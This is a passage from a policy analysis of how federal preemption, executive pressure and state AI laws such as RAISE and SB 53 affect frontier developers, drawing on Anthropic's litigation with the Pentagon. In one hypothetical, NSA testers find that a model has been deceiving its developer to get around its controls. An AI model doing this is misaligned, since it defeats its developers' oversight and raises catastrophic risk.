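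The order in which Congress acts may matter more. Many Republicans want to displace state laws, and they might accept limits on the president in exchange. If Congress displaced state laws first, supporters of those limits would have less to trade. Developers, no longer subject to the state laws, might also lobby less for a federal one. Preemption without those limits could therefore leave developers exposed to executive pressure for years, even if everyone who voted for it expected a better statute to follow.

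### Would one federal statute protect developers better?

Supporters of a single federal law are right that only Congress can provide the most useful protections against executive pressure. No state legislature could limit federal officials' other powers or make a Commerce Department order expire after 45 days, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Congress could put the same limits on officials in a bill that lets states go further than the federal rules, so developers don't necessarily need preemption to get those limits. The limits and preemption appear together because legislators are bargaining. A developer worried about executive pressure should therefore read the limits on officials before the preemption clause.

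A single federal law would also free companies from a second set of demands, but this would help them little at present because the three state frontier laws are similar. Federal rules that changed with each administration could be a greater burden than stable state rules.

The Anthropic case is also a reason to be cautious about any new federal statute. Section 4713 already requires findings, notice and court review when the government uses its power to exclude a company. Anthropic went to court and lost 200 days later. According to Bloomberg Government, the judges accepted in April that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, but left the exclusion in force.

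Court review protects a developer much less if the test is so broad that officials nearly always meet it. The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act could prove as broad as "manipulate" in section 4713 unless Congress defines it more tightly.

The full D.C. Circuit might still narrow section 4713. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favoring the executive, and expects it to rehear Anthropic's case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials urged it to do so in October, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

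### When a state wants disclosure and Washington wants secrecy

A developer may owe a state a report on something that federal officials want to keep secret. Suppose that in February 2027, NSA testers notice that a model has been deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and they tell the company. New York's RAISE Act would give the company 72 hours to report the incident. If the evidence came from the classified benchmark, federal law would forbid the company from sending the details to state officials who lack clearances.

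The company could usually obey both governments by reporting what the model did and leaving out how the NSA found it. State officials would then know about the danger but might not be able to judge how serious it was. All three state laws also let developers redact published documents for national security reasons.

Sensitive but unclassified information is a harder case. The White House prefers to keep its unclassified voluntary framework secret, but that preference has no legal force against a state statute. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. If the NSA spent a month testing the model, the developer would have trouble leaving that out.

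SB 53 has an exception for federal contracts, so a federal agency might be able to keep information out of a California report by making confidentiality a condition of testing. A court would have to decide whether a voluntary testing agreement counts as such a contract. If it does, developers and agencies could weaken a state disclosure law by private agreement, without an act of Congress.

When a report contains classified information, a single federal reporting system would help developers, because they could give the full account once, to people with clearances. Congress could create one without displacing state laws, since California can already accept a suitable federal standard, and the federal office receiving the reports could send the states an unclassified version.

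### States can apply pressure too

Newsom's order protects companies from improper federal designations but also places demands on them. It gave state officials 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain how they prevent harmful bias, unlawful surveillance and other abuses. The order describes public procurement as one of a government's most powerful tools for shaping "market behavior". Hegseth used military procurement in much the same way when he demanded an "any lawful use" clause.

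Morgan Lewis warned that the certifications could work as "de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want state business. Bloomberg Government's column *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* said more bluntly that such companies must follow California's rules, with "no legislation needed". Critics of the White House say much the same about its voluntary framework.

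California's certifications need not conflict with the Pentagon's terms. A company can promise the state that it guards against unlawful surveillance and still let the military use its model for any lawful purpose. The certifications on bias could cause more trouble. The Center for American Progress points to a Trump order against "woke AI", and a developer that adjusted its model to satisfy California might displease federal buyers. The developer could sell two versions, much as Anthropic already sells the government a separate model called Claude Gov.

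Newsom's order also asks for reforms to keep the state from hiring companies or people found by a court to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Under those reforms, a developer that accepted a federal surveillance contract could lose state business in California if a judge later ruled the work illegal.

Developers have some protection against states that use purchasing to pressure them. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from repeat violators of federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had already regulated. In 2000 it struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. California is on firm legal footing when it buys Claude for its usefulness and low price. Its legal position would be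 weaker if it used contracts to punish a developer for helping the military, especially once Congress had passed a detailed AI law.

State officials can use informal threats too. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue Maria Vullo over claims that, as head of New York's Department of Financial Services, she pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views. New York has put its new frontier AI office in the same department.

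A developer in a dispute with a state may get federal support, as xAI did when the Justice Department joined its Colorado suit. But a developer on good terms with one government can still come into conflict with the other. OpenAI accepted the federal delay of GPT-5.6 in June, and California sued the company in November.

### How companies have responded

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court while trying to calm the dispute. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Amodei apologized for a leaked memo criticizing the administration while the company was planning to sue. The lawsuits did not end Anthropic's work with the government. In August, Lin noted that officials were discussing how to use the company's Mythos model in "an array of sensitive contexts".

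Anthropic sued and won an injunction against the broadest measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, but it remains excluded from defense work. It negotiated with the Commerce Department over export controls instead, and those ended after 18 days. The company had a clear route to court under procurement law but a poor one under export law, so a stronger right to judicial review might change how a developer negotiates, even if it never sues.

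OpenAI has mostly accepted federal requests. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic. The think tank suspects that OpenAI had learned from its competitor's treatment, though OpenAI may just have been willing to accept terms that Anthropic was not. Either way, the only consequence of cooperating was a short delay to GPT-5.6, which was much less severe than what Anthropic faced for refusing.

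Companies with their own government contracts tended to be careful about how they helped Anthropic. Microsoft asked the California court to pause the designation, but said the best outcome would be a "negotiated resolution" that set no broad legal precedent. Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, but Lima-Strong and Hendrix do not list a brief from either company.

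Trade associations let companies object with less risk of drawing attention to themselves. CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) says the group and three others filed briefs in both courts, and Lin cited their California brief when she granted the first injunction. After the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, CCIA's president said the decision "should alarm any government contractor". Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

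These companies had different reasons to settle or fight, but a private settlement hurts everyone else by leaving legal questions unresolved. Anthropic's deal with Commerce left the next developer without a ruling. A settlement with the Pentagon on the terms Microsoft wanted would also have left the meaning of the procurement laws unclear, although after the D.C. Circuit's ruling Anthropic might now prefer that outcome.

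In its October draft bill, Anthropic was willing to give up some state laws, and the bill would put a judge between the company and federal officials. Anthropic had faced the most federal pressure of any developer and had the most support from California. Its position suggests that a developer under pressure may value a judge's involvement more than some state laws, although Anthropic also has a commercial interest in having fewer state rules.
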